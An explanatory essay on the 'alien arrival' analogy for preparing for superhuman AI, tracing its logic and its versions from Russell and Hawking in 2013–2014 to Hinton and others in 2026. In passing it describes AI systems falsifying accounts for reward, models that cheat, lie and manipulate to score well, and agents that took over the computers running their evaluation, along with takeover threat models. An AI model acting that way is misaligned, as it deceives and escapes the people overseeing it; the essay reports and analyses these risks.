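# The alien arrival analogy for preparing for superhuman AI

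## What the argument says

The alien arrival argument uses a comparison to argue for preparing early for artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability. If people learned that a more capable alien civilization would reach Earth within a few decades, they would prepare for it. AI more capable than people may also arrive within decades, so people should prepare for that too. Several writers have made versions of this comparison since 2014.

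The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, made the analogy well known. Their article *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which the British newspaper The Independent printed on 1 May 2014, responded to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about machine intelligence then in cinemas. They wrote that such a film tempts people to treat highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so could be the worst mistake in history. They thought AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, but might also be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks.

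The authors argued that experts were not doing all they could, even with so much at stake. Suppose a superior alien civilization sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades". Would humanity reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on"? Probably not, they wrote, but this was more or less what was happening with AI. In an earlier version, which the Huffington Post had carried by 22 April with the authors in a different order, the aliens send a text message (Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues, 2014).

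Superhuman AI means an AI system, or a population of them, more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Independent article included a computer's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* among its landmarks, but a machine that beats every champion at one game is not superhuman in this sense if it cannot also run a laboratory or negotiate a contract. The article envisaged technology that could outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, out-manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not even understand. According to the article, no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. It also cited Irving Good, who saw in 1965 that a machine of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, so that the change might come explosively. The definition does not specify how fast the change would happen, and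 it includes the case where very many systems working together outdo human institutions, even if no single system stands out.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A very capable system can still have the wrong goals. For example, a firm might train a system by rewarding it whenever reported profits rise. The owners want a better business, but a system that falsifies the accounts gets the same reward. If the system is weak, an auditor catches the fraud and somebody repairs the system, but perhaps nobody catches it if the system plans better than the auditor. The four authors came close to the idea of alignment, without using the word, when they wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. Alignment does not settle who controls AI, because a system that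 faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with its user.

### The five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Told that a more capable civilization would arrive in a few decades, humanity should start preparing at once, and would.
2. The reason is that a foreseeable arrival of more capable agents, whose aims people cannot count on, calls for work that takes time.
3. Superhuman AI shares those features.
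4. Little preparation for it is under way.
5. So preparation for superhuman AI should begin.

The 2014 article contains most of these steps, though not in order. The question about the reply gives step 1, the complaint about AI gives step 4, and the closing appeal to ask what people can do now gives step 5. Material for step 3 is scattered through the earlier paragraphs on machines and control. Step 2 is missing because the article relies on readers to see that the reply was absurd and does not explain why.

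Anyone who wants to test the argument therefore has to supply step 2, and may get it wrong. The philosopher Trudy Govier (1989) observed in *Analogies and Missing Premises* that people often sense an important resemblance between two cases without being able to spell it out. A critic who supplies the wrong general reason can end up refuting a claim the argument doesn't depend on. Someone might think, for instance, that humanity should prepare for the aliens because they would be dangerous, or just because their arrival would be the biggest news in history. Each reason makes different facts about AI relevant. The version in step 2 assumes less than the first, since it requires only doubt about what the newcomers want, and is more specific than the second.

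Step 1 combines a forecast that humanity *would* prepare for the aliens with a judgement that it *should*. The newspaper text includes only the forecast, put as a rhetorical question, but the argument's conclusion is about what humanity should do, which doesn't follow from a forecast alone. The forecast still helps the argument, because a reader who finds the casual reply ridiculous has already judged that humanity should prepare. That judgement could be right even if governments would in fact dither over the aliens too.

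The first three steps already support the claim that people ought to prepare for superhuman AI. Step 4 adds that they are hardly doing so, which the four authors based on the scarcity of serious research outside a few non-profit institutes. This is a factual claim about the time when they wrote, and it could become false without affecting the first three steps. People would then have to ask whether the work under way was enough.

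### Parity and prediction

This is an argument by parity, which holds that two cases alike in the features that matter call for the same treatment. It is easy to mistake for a prediction because many arguments from analogy are predictions. The philosopher Paul Bartha gives their general form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). When two things are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, we infer that the second has that feature too, or one like it. If observers could check for the further feature, the argument is a prediction, which Govier calls an inductive analogy. She contrasts this with an a priori analogy, whose conclusion is a decision about how to describe or treat a case.

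*By Parity of Reasoning* (Woods and Hudak, 1989) gives two examples that show the difference between using an analogy to predict something and using one to argue for what someone should do. Someone who has seen lobsters turn red in boiling water predicts that the next lobster will too, and boiling it will test the prediction. A father who gives pocket money to one of his young sons should, other things being equal, give some to the other. Observing whether the second boy gets any won't show whether he should. The father can defend treating them differently by pointing to a difference that bears on pocket money, such as the second boy's bad behaviour, but not to an irrelevant one, such as his darker hair.

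The alien arrival argument is an a priori analogy, like the pocket money example. Its conclusion is about what people should do. By itself, it gives no reason to expect superhuman AI sooner, or to expect it to behave as aliens would. For the same reason, it does not matter that the aliens are made up. Govier writes that the comparison case in an a priori analogy can be hypothetical and even fanciful. Her example is the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, which nobody rejects on the grounds that the case it describes has never happened. In that case, a stranger wakes to find a famous violinist connected to her kidneys and has to decide whether she must stay connected.

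The label "a priori" can be misleading, however. Guarini argues that at least some of Govier's examples have a strong empirical side, and the alien analogy has one too. People can judge the casual reply to the aliens just by thinking about it, but whether superhuman AI shares the features in step 2 depends on facts about AI.

Woods and Hudak define an argument by parity of reasoning more strictly than the pocket-money example suggests. On their definition, it is an argument that two other arguments share a structure, so either both succeed or both fail. A person can therefore avoid the alien arrival argument's conclusion without finding a difference between the two cases, by saying that humanity need not prepare for the aliens either. Few people will want to say this, but it would be consistent. The argument does rule out preparing for the aliens while ignoring AI, unless one can show a relevant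 difference.

A sharper objection is that the argument doesn't need the aliens. If step 2 is true in general, it and step 3 are enough to conclude that people should prepare for superhuman AI. Govier agrees that the premises about the imagined case become logically redundant once someone adds the general reason to an a priori analogy as a premise. But she resists adding it, because the general claim is often harder to state, and more open to doubt, than the verdict on the single case. She thinks the argument implies some general claim without depending on it. Freeman (2013), in *Govier's Distinguishing A Priori from Inductive Arguments by Analogy*, gives the imagined case the smaller role of helping the listener see the connection between the features and the verdict. Philosophers still dispute the point, and Liao (2024) defends the view that the comparison cannot be eliminated from an argument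 by analogy.

For practical purposes, Freeman's account is enough. Disputes about AI tend to stall, with each side dismissing the other's considerations as irrelevant or as assuming what they should prove. Woods and Hudak call this a stand-off and suggest that an analogy can break it by moving to a case on which both sides agree. Two people who disagree about machine intelligence may well agree at once about the message. They can then ask what made the casual reply foolish, which leads them to something like step 2. Someone who does not think the reply was foolish gets no help from the analogy and will need a direct argument for step 2.

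### Which differences count

Aliens and AI systems differ in many ways, but counting the differences is no use in judging the analogy. On an older view, which Bartha traces to Aristotle and John Stuart Mill, each resemblance strengthens an analogy and each difference weakens it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too.

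Bartha's test has two steps. The first is to state explicitly what connects the shared features to the further feature in the original case. The second is to check whether any feature that connection depends on is known to be missing in the new case. Bartha calls such a missing feature a critical disanalogy. He designed the test for arguments meant to show that a hypothesis is worth investigating, many of them in mathematics and science, but it can be applied fairly easily to a decision. Woods and Hudak likewise count a dissimilarity as a disanalogy only if it is relevant.

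They also show how an analogy can fail this test while the verdict on the imagined case still holds. They argue that disconnecting the violinist is permissible partly because the arrangement is of unknown length (nine months, nine years, a lifetime) and takes away movement, privacy and income, and that pregnancy in general does not have those features. Their method of finding what supports the verdict, then looking for it in the other case, is sound even if their list is debatable.

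The verdict of the alien arrival argument rests on step 2. A difference between aliens and AI therefore matters only if it affects whether people can foresee the arrival, whether the newcomers will be more capable, whether people can count on their aims, or whether useful preparation takes time. It does not matter in itself that aliens would cross interstellar space while AI systems run in data centres. The fact that people build AI systems might matter a great deal if building them gave people a way to make sure of the systems' aims, but that fact alone does not show that it does.

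A critic can also challenge step 2 by accepting its features but giving a stronger reason against acting on them. Freeman stresses that conclusions by a priori analogy hold only other things being equal. He compares them to the duty to keep a promise, which gives way in Plato's example of a man who has promised to return a weapon and finds its owner deranged. If early work on superhuman AI reliably made it arrive sooner and in worse hands, the case for starting that work would be much weaker, even though every feature in step 2 would still be present. Preparation for the aliens faces no similar objection, since studying them would not make their ships arrive sooner.

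### What the argument does not claim

The imagined message contains a date but no information about the aliens' intentions. Someone can accept the argument without believing that AI will be hostile, because step 2 requires only that people cannot count on its aims, and indifference would be enough to meet that condition. The writer Sam Harris illustrates this with ants in a TED talk transcribed on Amara. People do not go out of their way to harm ants, he says, and even step over them on the pavement, but destroy them without a qualm when they are in the way of a building.

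In 2010, Hawking warned that a more advanced alien civilization would probably destroy humanity, basing this on humanity's own history (Livio 2015, in *Intelligent Machines*). This is a prediction by analogy, like the one about lobsters, and it is reliable only to the extent that human history is a guide to other civilizations. The 2014 argument does not use this prediction. Livio adds that Hawking's warnings about aliens and AI, taken seriously, could imply that people should neither search for advanced civilizations nor try to build superior machines, a conclusion that goes further than the argument's five steps.

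The argument does not assign a probability to catastrophe. The Independent article described humanity as facing "potentially the best or worst thing" in its history, without giving odds. Someone who expects superhuman AI to turn out well can accept every step of the argument, just as someone who expects friendly aliens can still want to be ready for them. The argument does require some chance of a bad outcome. How small that chance can be before preparation stops being worthwhile depends on the resources preparation requires.

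The argument also doesn't establish which preparation is best. A planet expecting visitors might train linguists, build defences, decide who will speak for it, or try to hide, and agreeing that the casual reply is foolish does not help anyone choose among these. The list also can't simply be copied for AI, because defences against ships would not work against software. The University of Cambridge (2014) described the article, in a notice of 6 May, as a call for more research on the possible risks of AI; three of its four authors sat on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The article itself ends with a broader appeal for everyone to ask what they can do now to improve the chances of gaining the benefits and avoiding the risks.

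## Who has used the comparison, and how its wording changed

The 2014 newspaper article made the comparison widely known, but Stuart Russell, who co-wrote it, had already used the comparison in a 2013 talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, a small museum in south London. He describes the talk in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control. The audience was mostly retired people with no scientific training. Russell offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilization visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose the last, partly because such an AI might bring about some of the others.

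Russell then told the audience that the arrival of superintelligent AI would in many ways resemble that of the aliens, except that AI was much more likely to come and people had some say over it. He said there would be pandemonium if aliens gave thirty to fifty years' notice, whereas the response to AI had been underwhelming. The alien passage in the 2014 article kept the contrast between the two responses but left out both differences.

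### Russell's email and its early retellings

Sam Harris took Russell's version to a far larger audience in 2016, in the TED talk that also contains his ant analogy. He credited Russell and set the notice at fifty years. His aliens tell the people of Earth when they will land and advise them to get ready. Harris was answering AI researchers who reassure the public by saying that superhuman AI is fifty or a hundred years away. He replied that this was no reason for comfort, because nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building such a machine safely. His reply supplies much of step 2. He called for something like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests.

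Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, reported another of Russell's versions in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In this version, radio signals arrive from space, telescopes spot a spaceship, and the aliens will land in thirty years. Yudkowsky added that anyone who says nothing can be done until the aliens are closer should have a schedule, counting back from the landing, of what to do and when to start. He argued that someone without a schedule is just procrastinating and has probably not looked very hard for things to do today.

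By the time *Human Compatible* came out, Russell had turned the notice into an exchange of emails. The aliens write, in the wording Time gives, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Unlike in the 2014 version, nobody has read the message, which is perhaps a fairer picture of how most governments treated superhuman AI in the 2010s.

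Russell also made the comparison with an asteroid instead of aliens. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Slate Star Codex post *Book Review* quotes Russell's reply from *Human Compatible*. He argues that if astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take.

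Harris, Yudkowsky and Russell were all arguing against the view that the danger from AI is too remote to bother with. A long notice period helps their argument, because if people would start preparing for aliens due in fifty years, then a fifty-year wait doesn't justify doing nothing about AI.

They mostly wanted people to start on research. Russell's programme, as the Slate Star Codex review describes it, is to build machines that treat human commands as evidence about what people want but remain unsure what that is. If people tried to switch such a machine off, it would take this as a sign that it was going wrong and let them do so. In 2019, Russell could present sceptics and believers as agreeing on what to do. He closed his survey of the debate with a quotation in which both want a couple of bright people working on the preliminary aspects of the problem, with no panic and no attempt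 to ban AI research.

### Aliens from a laboratory

Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who founded the company Unanimous AI, used a version in which the alien originates on Earth. His picture book *Arrival Mind* (2020) portrays a machine mind with "a billion eyes and ears". His 2022 guest article for VentureBeat opens by announcing that an alien species is on its way, which some experts expect within thirty years and others insist will come far sooner. He then explains that the alien will hatch in a research lab at a university or large corporation. It is the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI that reaches or exceeds human-level cognition.

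Russell's versions treat aliens and AI as two separate cases, and the listener has to apply a judgement about the aliens to AI. Rosenberg instead claims that AGI *is* an alien intelligence, as foreign and dangerous as one from a distant planet, and this claim needs evidence about AI itself. His evidence is the way these systems are made. In his account, engineers feed huge datasets to algorithms that adjust their own parameters millions of times, until something intelligent emerges whose workings are too complex for people to understand. He argues that training on human data produces a mind that knows people very well but isn't like them.

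The opacity Rosenberg describes is a reasonable ground for saying that people cannot count on the aims of such a system, as step 2 requires. But he goes further, writing that if AGI behaves like every other intelligent species, it will put its own interests first, and he expects it to become a rival. This is another prediction by analogy, from animals that evolved to survive and reproduce to machines that engineers train, and it depends mostly on the assumption that AGI will behave like those animals.

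Rosenberg offers an explanation for the lack of urgency that is not in Russell's email. He expects people to give these machines friendly faces and voices and to feel a kinship with them as their own creation. As a result, people will not fear them as they would creatures in a starship, though he thinks they should fear them more. His practical advice is milder than his language. He wants AI that monitors and manipulates the public to be regulated, and people to stay involved in automated decisions. He rules out stopping AI development because, he says, no innovation has ever been contained.

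Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI systems, reached a similar diagnosis in the spring of 2023, when he had just left Google. According to The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), published on 6 May, he said it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite realised it "because they speak very good English". The remark is often quoted alongside Russell's email, but it makes a different point. It explains why people who would notice a spaceship might overlook a chatbot. It cannot be an argument for getting ready early, because Hinton's aliens are already here and gave no notice.

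The historian Yuval Noah Harari also used the alien comparison that September, at the CogX technology festival in London.

Russell returned to his email in 2023. That March he had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, along with more than 30,000 other people. He told Time that the letter and recent advances had made governments receptive to the idea that they needed to act on safety. "At the end of March," he said, "humanity returned to the office." He was withdrawing part of step 4 of the five steps. But he also described a race between the arrival of general-purpose AI and the discovery of how to make it safe, and thought it more likely than before that the AI would come first.

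### The invasion fleet and the summons

From 2025, "alien beings" became Hinton's usual name for what AI companies are making. Nicholas Thompson interviewed him in July 2025 in a session titled *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch), and Hinton gave a lecture with the same title at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 26 May 2026 (MIT IMES, 2026). In the abstract of another MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he promises to speculate on why the public isn't more scared of an AI takeover. He particularly criticizes the ideas that language models merely recombine words they have seen and that AI systems cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires. People who hold either idea would presumably not see AI as the arrival of alien beings.

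The invasion fleet version dates from the same period. *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation*, a December 2025 blog post, reports Hinton asking people to suppose that a fleet of aliens vastly smarter than humanity will reach Earth in ten years. He says the whole world would be "terrified and united in preparation", and that humanity does face such an arrival, except that people are building the aliens themselves. A blog is weak evidence of anyone's exact words, and in another version of the remark a telescope has sighted the fleet. The details that matter for the argument are the ten years, the invasion and the admission that people are building the invaders.

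By mid-2026, the emphasis had shifted to how capable the newcomers would be and how soon they would arrive. According to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Hinton says these beings will soon be much smarter than people.

Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In an interview with George Stephanopoulos on ABC's *This Week* on 13 September, Coxon changed the comparison again, likening the creation of superintelligence to summoning an alien species. He said it was rather frightening to think of it as an alien mind that people do not fully understand.

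Two Russian outlets translate the remark differently. In Life.ru's *«Довольно страшно»*, Coxon calls the comparison quite apt, but in m24.ru's *Экс-сотрудник OpenAI Коксон сравнил ИИ с разумом пришельца*, he says that people often make it. Both translations mention the summoning and the fear. If the second is closer to his English, he was not claiming to have invented the comparison.

Coxon clearly wanted a slowdown between the companies building AI. The day before his interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a letter calling for AI companies to slow development. Coxon called the letter a substantial step towards that slowdown, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). He also said that conversations about the technology's big risks now came up perhaps twice a week, wherever you worked in the company.

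Hinton's interview with The Guardian followed on 13 October 2026. According to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he said that people were creating beings of a different kind and that society had barely a couple of years to adapt. Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton* words these remarks as "another species" and "a few years". Because both articles report his remarks in translation, the safest reading is a handful of years at most.

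In the same interview, Hinton made a second comparison, which may suit his view better than the fleet does. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that you would not get on a bus if someone told you there was a 10% possibility of it crashing. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at 10–20%. Infobae reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips most AI firms use, dismissed such figures as unscientific and harmful. Hinton answered that the numbers are meant to convey a serious risk, and that people would get no second chance if AI took over. Hinton did not defend the 10–20% as a measurement here, so Huang's complaint about its basis stands. But the bus argument would work with a much smaller number if the loss is permanent and large.

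### The versions compared

The table gives the versions in order of date, with Russell's 2013 talk and 2019 book together because they share a notice period.

| Speaker and date | Notice | Who the aliens are | Are they hostile? | What the audience should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2013 and 2019 | 30–50 years | A superior civilization that announces itself | Not stated, though the email begins "Be warned" | Start research on control now |
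| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014 | A few decades | A superior civilization that sends a message | Not stated | Study the risks and ask what can be done now |
| Harris, 2016 | 50 years | A civilization that sends a message | Not stated | Start a Manhattan Project for safe AI |
| Yudkowsky reporting Russell, 2017 | 30 years | Visitors whose signals and ship people have detected | Not stated | Work out what needs to start today |
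| Rosenberg, 2022 | Within 30 years, perhaps far sooner | AGI born in a laboratory | Probably a rival | Regulate manipulative AI and keep people in decisions |
| Hinton, May 2023 | None; they have landed | AI systems that speak good English | They could wipe out humanity | Realise what has arrived |
| Hinton, 2025 | Ten years | An invasion fleet that people are constructing | Yes | Take fright and prepare |
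| Coxon, September 2026 | None stated | A species that people summon | Unknown; people do not fully understand its mind | Slow development down |
| Hinton, October 2026 | A couple of years to adapt | Beings of a different kind that people are creating | A serious risk of extinction | Regulate the industry from outside |

The most visible change is that the notice given before the aliens arrive fell from decades to years. Some of this is just time passing. Counting down from Russell's 2013 talk would leave eighteen to thirty-eight years in 2025, but Hinton gave ten, so the imagined arrival date also became earlier. These figures are poor evidence about forecasts, though, because speakers will choose a long notice to show that a remote danger still deserves work, or a short one to alarm people. Hinton's latest figure is also for the time left to adapt, which is not quite the same as the time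 until arrival.

With fifty years' notice of an arrival, the only dispute is whether to start preparing yet. Hardly anyone would say it is too early with two years left, but some of the useful work may take longer than that. Yudkowsky's schedule is more helpful than Hinton's fleet when time is short, because it would show which tasks people should already have begun and which they could still finish.

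The aliens also changed gradually from correspondents into invaders. The version of Russell's analogy that Yudkowsky reported in 2017 already had a spaceship, and five years later Rosenberg described creatures speeding towards Earth, if only to contrast them with his home-grown aliens. Hinton added the word "invasion". In the earlier versions nobody knows what the visitors want, but an invasion is hostile by definition. This makes the conclusion about the aliens almost impossible to reject, but it makes the step from aliens to AI harder, since a critic can now answer that nobody has shown AI to be an enemy. The word also overstates Hinton's own position. He puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, so he thinks humanity will probably survive. Russell's ambiguous email fits that estimate better than an invasion does.

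Harris made neither of these changes. He repeated Russell's scenario, with credit, but gave humanity more warning, and he was unusually clear about why the work could not wait. Yudkowsky also kept Russell's scenario and added a way to test the people who reject it. Rosenberg and Coxon changed the scenario by making humanity responsible for the aliens' coming. Hinton did the same and changed the aliens' intentions.

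Several of the speakers also came to mean something different by "prepare". In 2014 and 2016 it meant research, and in 2019 Russell could treat a ban on AI research as something neither side wanted. In 2023 he signed a call to pause. Coxon wants a slowdown between companies. Hinton's proposals differ from one another. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he told The Guardian an independent authority should approve each model before release, as the American Food and Drug Administration does for drugs, on good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. The same article quotes a CNN segment in which he called it foolish to keep developing these systems "until we understand how we can live with them". Companies could keep building under the first proposal while they gathered their evidence, but the second would have them stop until someone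 had solved a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

Hinton still supports preparation in the older sense. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) describes interviews and talks from around 19 October 2026 in which he said that people should make AI systems that really care about them. He pointed to mothers and children as a case where the more capable party protects the weaker one. This is an alignment proposal, and no one has shown that it can work. It has no counterpart in the alien fleet analogy, because people could not shape the character of invaders who are already on their way.

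The image of an approaching fleet also fits poorly with the call to slow down, since people cannot delay the ships by working less. Hinton avoids this problem by adding that people are constructing the aliens, and Coxon by having people summon them, which they could stop doing partway through.

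## Which features of the aliens call for preparation

The imagined alien fleet has at least seven features. The aliens are more capable than people, nobody knows what they want, they take no orders from humans, there are many of them, they act together, they arrive on a known date, and humanity cannot turn them away. Step 2 of the argument uses only some of these features. If people would prepare because of one of the other features, and AI lacks that feature, the comparison fails.

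One way to find out which features of the aliens call for preparation is to change a single feature, leave the rest of Russell's email as it was, and ask whether people should still prepare. This test can miss a feature that matters. The aliens' cleverness and their numbers might each be reason enough to prepare, in which case removing one would not change the answer. Where that seems likely, the test has to remove both.

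### Changing one feature at a time

If the email ends with an assurance that the aliens come as friends, it should not change anyone's mind much, because the assurance is easy to write and conquerors would write it too. The message might even be the weapon, since Daily Maverick (2024) suggests that extraterrestrials could destroy humanity just by broadcasting a "killer code" that infests its computers. A careful government would want to read the attachments on an isolated machine before giving any weight to the friendly tone.

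An AI system's assurances deserve similar caution. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. (Paul Christiano, whose lectures Rob Wiblin introduces there, co-invented the technique of training AI on human feedback.) A system will learn to give friendly answers if the people rating it prefer them, whatever else it has learned.

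Doubt about the aliens' aims is a large part of the reason for preparing. If people knew the aliens were friendly, say from a long record of visits to other planets that had gone well, defences would be a waste. People would still have some work to do, such as deciding who gets the alien medicines first, but preparation would be much less urgent.

Aliens could call for preparation even if they were no more able than people. If ten billion aliens, no cleverer than people, were coming to live on Earth, the planet's population would more than double, and governments would have to find food, land and a legal status for the newcomers even if every one of them behaved well. A commenter on frontpage, a site that copies discussions from the programmers' forum Hacker News, proposed a version closer to present-day AI, in which a billion immortal aliens of average intelligence, with no sense of self,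 willingly work as slaves. The commenter expected AI of that kind to undermine the screen-based jobs of everyone at or below average intelligence, which is a good reason to prepare.

Either superior ability or large numbers would be enough to call for preparation, because either could let the aliens get their way against humanity's wishes. Thirty aliens of ordinary intelligence would have neither advantage, and their arrival would require a quarantine ward and some linguists, but not decades of work by the whole planet. Step 2 refers to "more capable agents", which is narrower than it needs to be. The definition of superhuman AI covers both ability and numbers, since it includes a population of systems as well as a single one.

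Some people doubt that intelligence brings power. A reader of The Argument, an online magazine, objected that arguments from human superiority over less intelligent things are "extremely specific in ways that don't generalize". The objection has some merit, because humans dominate other animals partly through their numbers and the tools each generation inherits from the last. It applies fairly well to a lone genius but much less well to a civilization, which can have those advantages too.

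People should certainly prepare for aliens that obey orders. One frontpage commenter thought a better scenario was one in which a government or armed group controls the aliens, and listed the American, Russian and Chinese governments alongside Hamas and al-Qaeda. In that scenario, people would need treaties about who may command the aliens and laws about what the aliens may be told to do. Research into what the aliens themselves want would matter much less.

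Independence therefore affects which preparation makes sense, and the alien analogy makes it too easy to assume. Hardly anyone imagines aliens without goals of their own, but the claim that AI will have such goals needs an argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the usual case for existential risk from AI in order to look for holes in it. The first claim in that case is that any given superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed", because goal-directed behaviour is probably economically valuable and training may produce it unintentionally. A listener who moves straight from aliens to AI will accept this claim without noticing that it needs an argument.

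Whether the aliens are united matters less, because divided aliens would also justify involving diplomats early. If they belonged to factions that distrusted one another, people might bargain with one against another, or Earth might become the place where they fought. How united AI systems would be is an open question. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *counterarguments to the basic ai risk case* argues that copies of one system could work together far more coherently than any corporation. Christiano and Wiblin compare the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation, to an attempted takeover. They say the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and lacked the ambition to take over fully. Agents that pursue a limited goal together might still come into conflict over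 a larger one.

Unlike the earlier changes, moving the landing to 500 years from today removes most of the reason for starting now, because the notice is so much longer than the time needed to prepare. If a defence takes fifty years to build, people could wait four centuries and then start with more money and better science. It would still make sense to spend a little now on finding out how long the work really takes, and on anything that will be impossible later, but the rest could reasonably wait.

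The case for preparing doesn't depend on knowing when the aliens will arrive. Suppose a defence takes fifty years to build, and the aliens say only that they will come sometime in the next 500 years, with every year equally likely. There is then a 10% chance that they land before a defence begun today is ready, and each year of delay adds 0.2 percentage points to that chance. Not knowing the date makes an early start more valuable. People who say that superhuman AI may be a long way off usually don't know that it is, so they are in a similar position.

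If the aliens had only a one per cent chance of arriving, less preparation would be justified, but some still would be, just as people buy fire insurance even though a fire is unlikely.

People would have reason to prepare for the aliens even if humanity had invited them. If the ships have left and nobody can recall them, the situation is the same as if they were coming uninvited. If another message would turn them back, people should still prepare, but they also have to decide whether to let the aliens come before the other work is finished. The inability to refuse therefore limits what people can do, but it is not part of the reason for preparing. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, treated the arrival of AI as both unstoppable and avoidable. He wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving," and he also urged the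 industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

Finally, suppose the ship carries infants whom humans will raise and who will grow up to be far abler than humans. People would then have some influence over the newcomers' aims. That makes early work more useful, because nobody has raised such a child before and mistakes may be impossible to correct once the children are grown. The preparation would look more like developmental psychology than defence. The upbringing might not shape their aims as intended, just as a cuckoo raised by reed warblers still grows up to be a cuckoo. People cannot count on the newcomers' aims until somebody has shown that the upbringing works.

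These cases suggest a looser version of step 2. People should start preparing early when three conditions hold: newcomers might arrive who could override them through skill or numbers, nobody can count on the aims of the newcomers or of whoever commands them, and preparation might take longer than the warning time allows. The other features mostly affect what the preparation should involve.

### Thirty aliens with an IQ of 300

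In an October 2025 post, *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight removed several of the aliens' features at once. As readers on frontpage describe it, a single ship brings thirty aliens. They do not reproduce much faster than people, they have no technological advantage, and no more ships are coming, but they have an IQ of 300. Dynomight says that an AI with an IQ of 300 might really arrive in the next few decades. Anyone who sees no risk in AI must either deny that such an AI might arrive or be sure that the aliens would be fine.

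An IQ of 300 can't be taken literally. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above average. One frontpage reader pointed out that IQ is a relative measure that peaks at about 196 with the present human population. Another suggested reading "300" as twice as smart as the smartest human.

That reading still treats intelligence as a single quantity, and the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to this. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Pinker's view that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent again, and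 that at some point they will pass humans. He says his argument depends on nothing more complicated than this.

Alexander's reply is enough to make sense of "cleverer than us", but it is less useful for working out what thirty clever aliens could do. If Pinker is right about experiments, the aliens would need laboratories, materials and time before they could cure or poison anyone, and people would at first control all three.

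Several readers were not alarmed by the aliens. One asked what was supposed to be scary about thirty beings with no better technology and no reinforcements, and was not worried about losing a job to them. This reader found the comparison unhelpful because they thought AI was riskier than the aliens in many ways.

Others replied that the aliens would soon acquire what they lack in the story. One suggested that somebody rich might clone them on an industrial scale, and the first reader agreed that this would be scarier. Another imagined that within ten years the aliens would be running the computer maker Dell and designing chips that crushed its competitors, or would have gone into politics. The second scenario assumes only that the aliens are good at business, while the cloning scenario also assumes that people want more of them than would exist naturally. That assumption is not far-fetched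 for AI, since companies already run many copies of the same model at once.

Because AI systems can be copied, their numbers could grow much faster than the aliens'. A commenter on the forum Lemmy thought that the aliens would probably be fine for two hundred years, with the risk rising as their population approached 100,000. Growing from thirty to 100,000 in two centuries would take a growth rate of about 4% a year, roughly twice the fastest rate the human population has ever reached worldwide. A company that started with thirty copies of an AI system and doubled the number every month would pass 100,000 within a year. Christiano and Wiblin say that automating AI research could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything.

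Dynomight left copying out in order to describe the scenario that needs the fewest assumptions and is hardest to dispute, rather than the likeliest one. In the replies on Lemmy, Dynomight agreed that copying makes the scenario more concerning but worried that it also increases the "surface area of disagreement". Some people might reject the comparison because they think AI will need enormous computing resources, and that physical limits on producing more of them will keep it from "reproducing". A similar objection applies to self-improvement. An AI with an IQ of 300 might appear only after a long process of improving itself, when it could not get much better without new hardware that humans would have to help provide.

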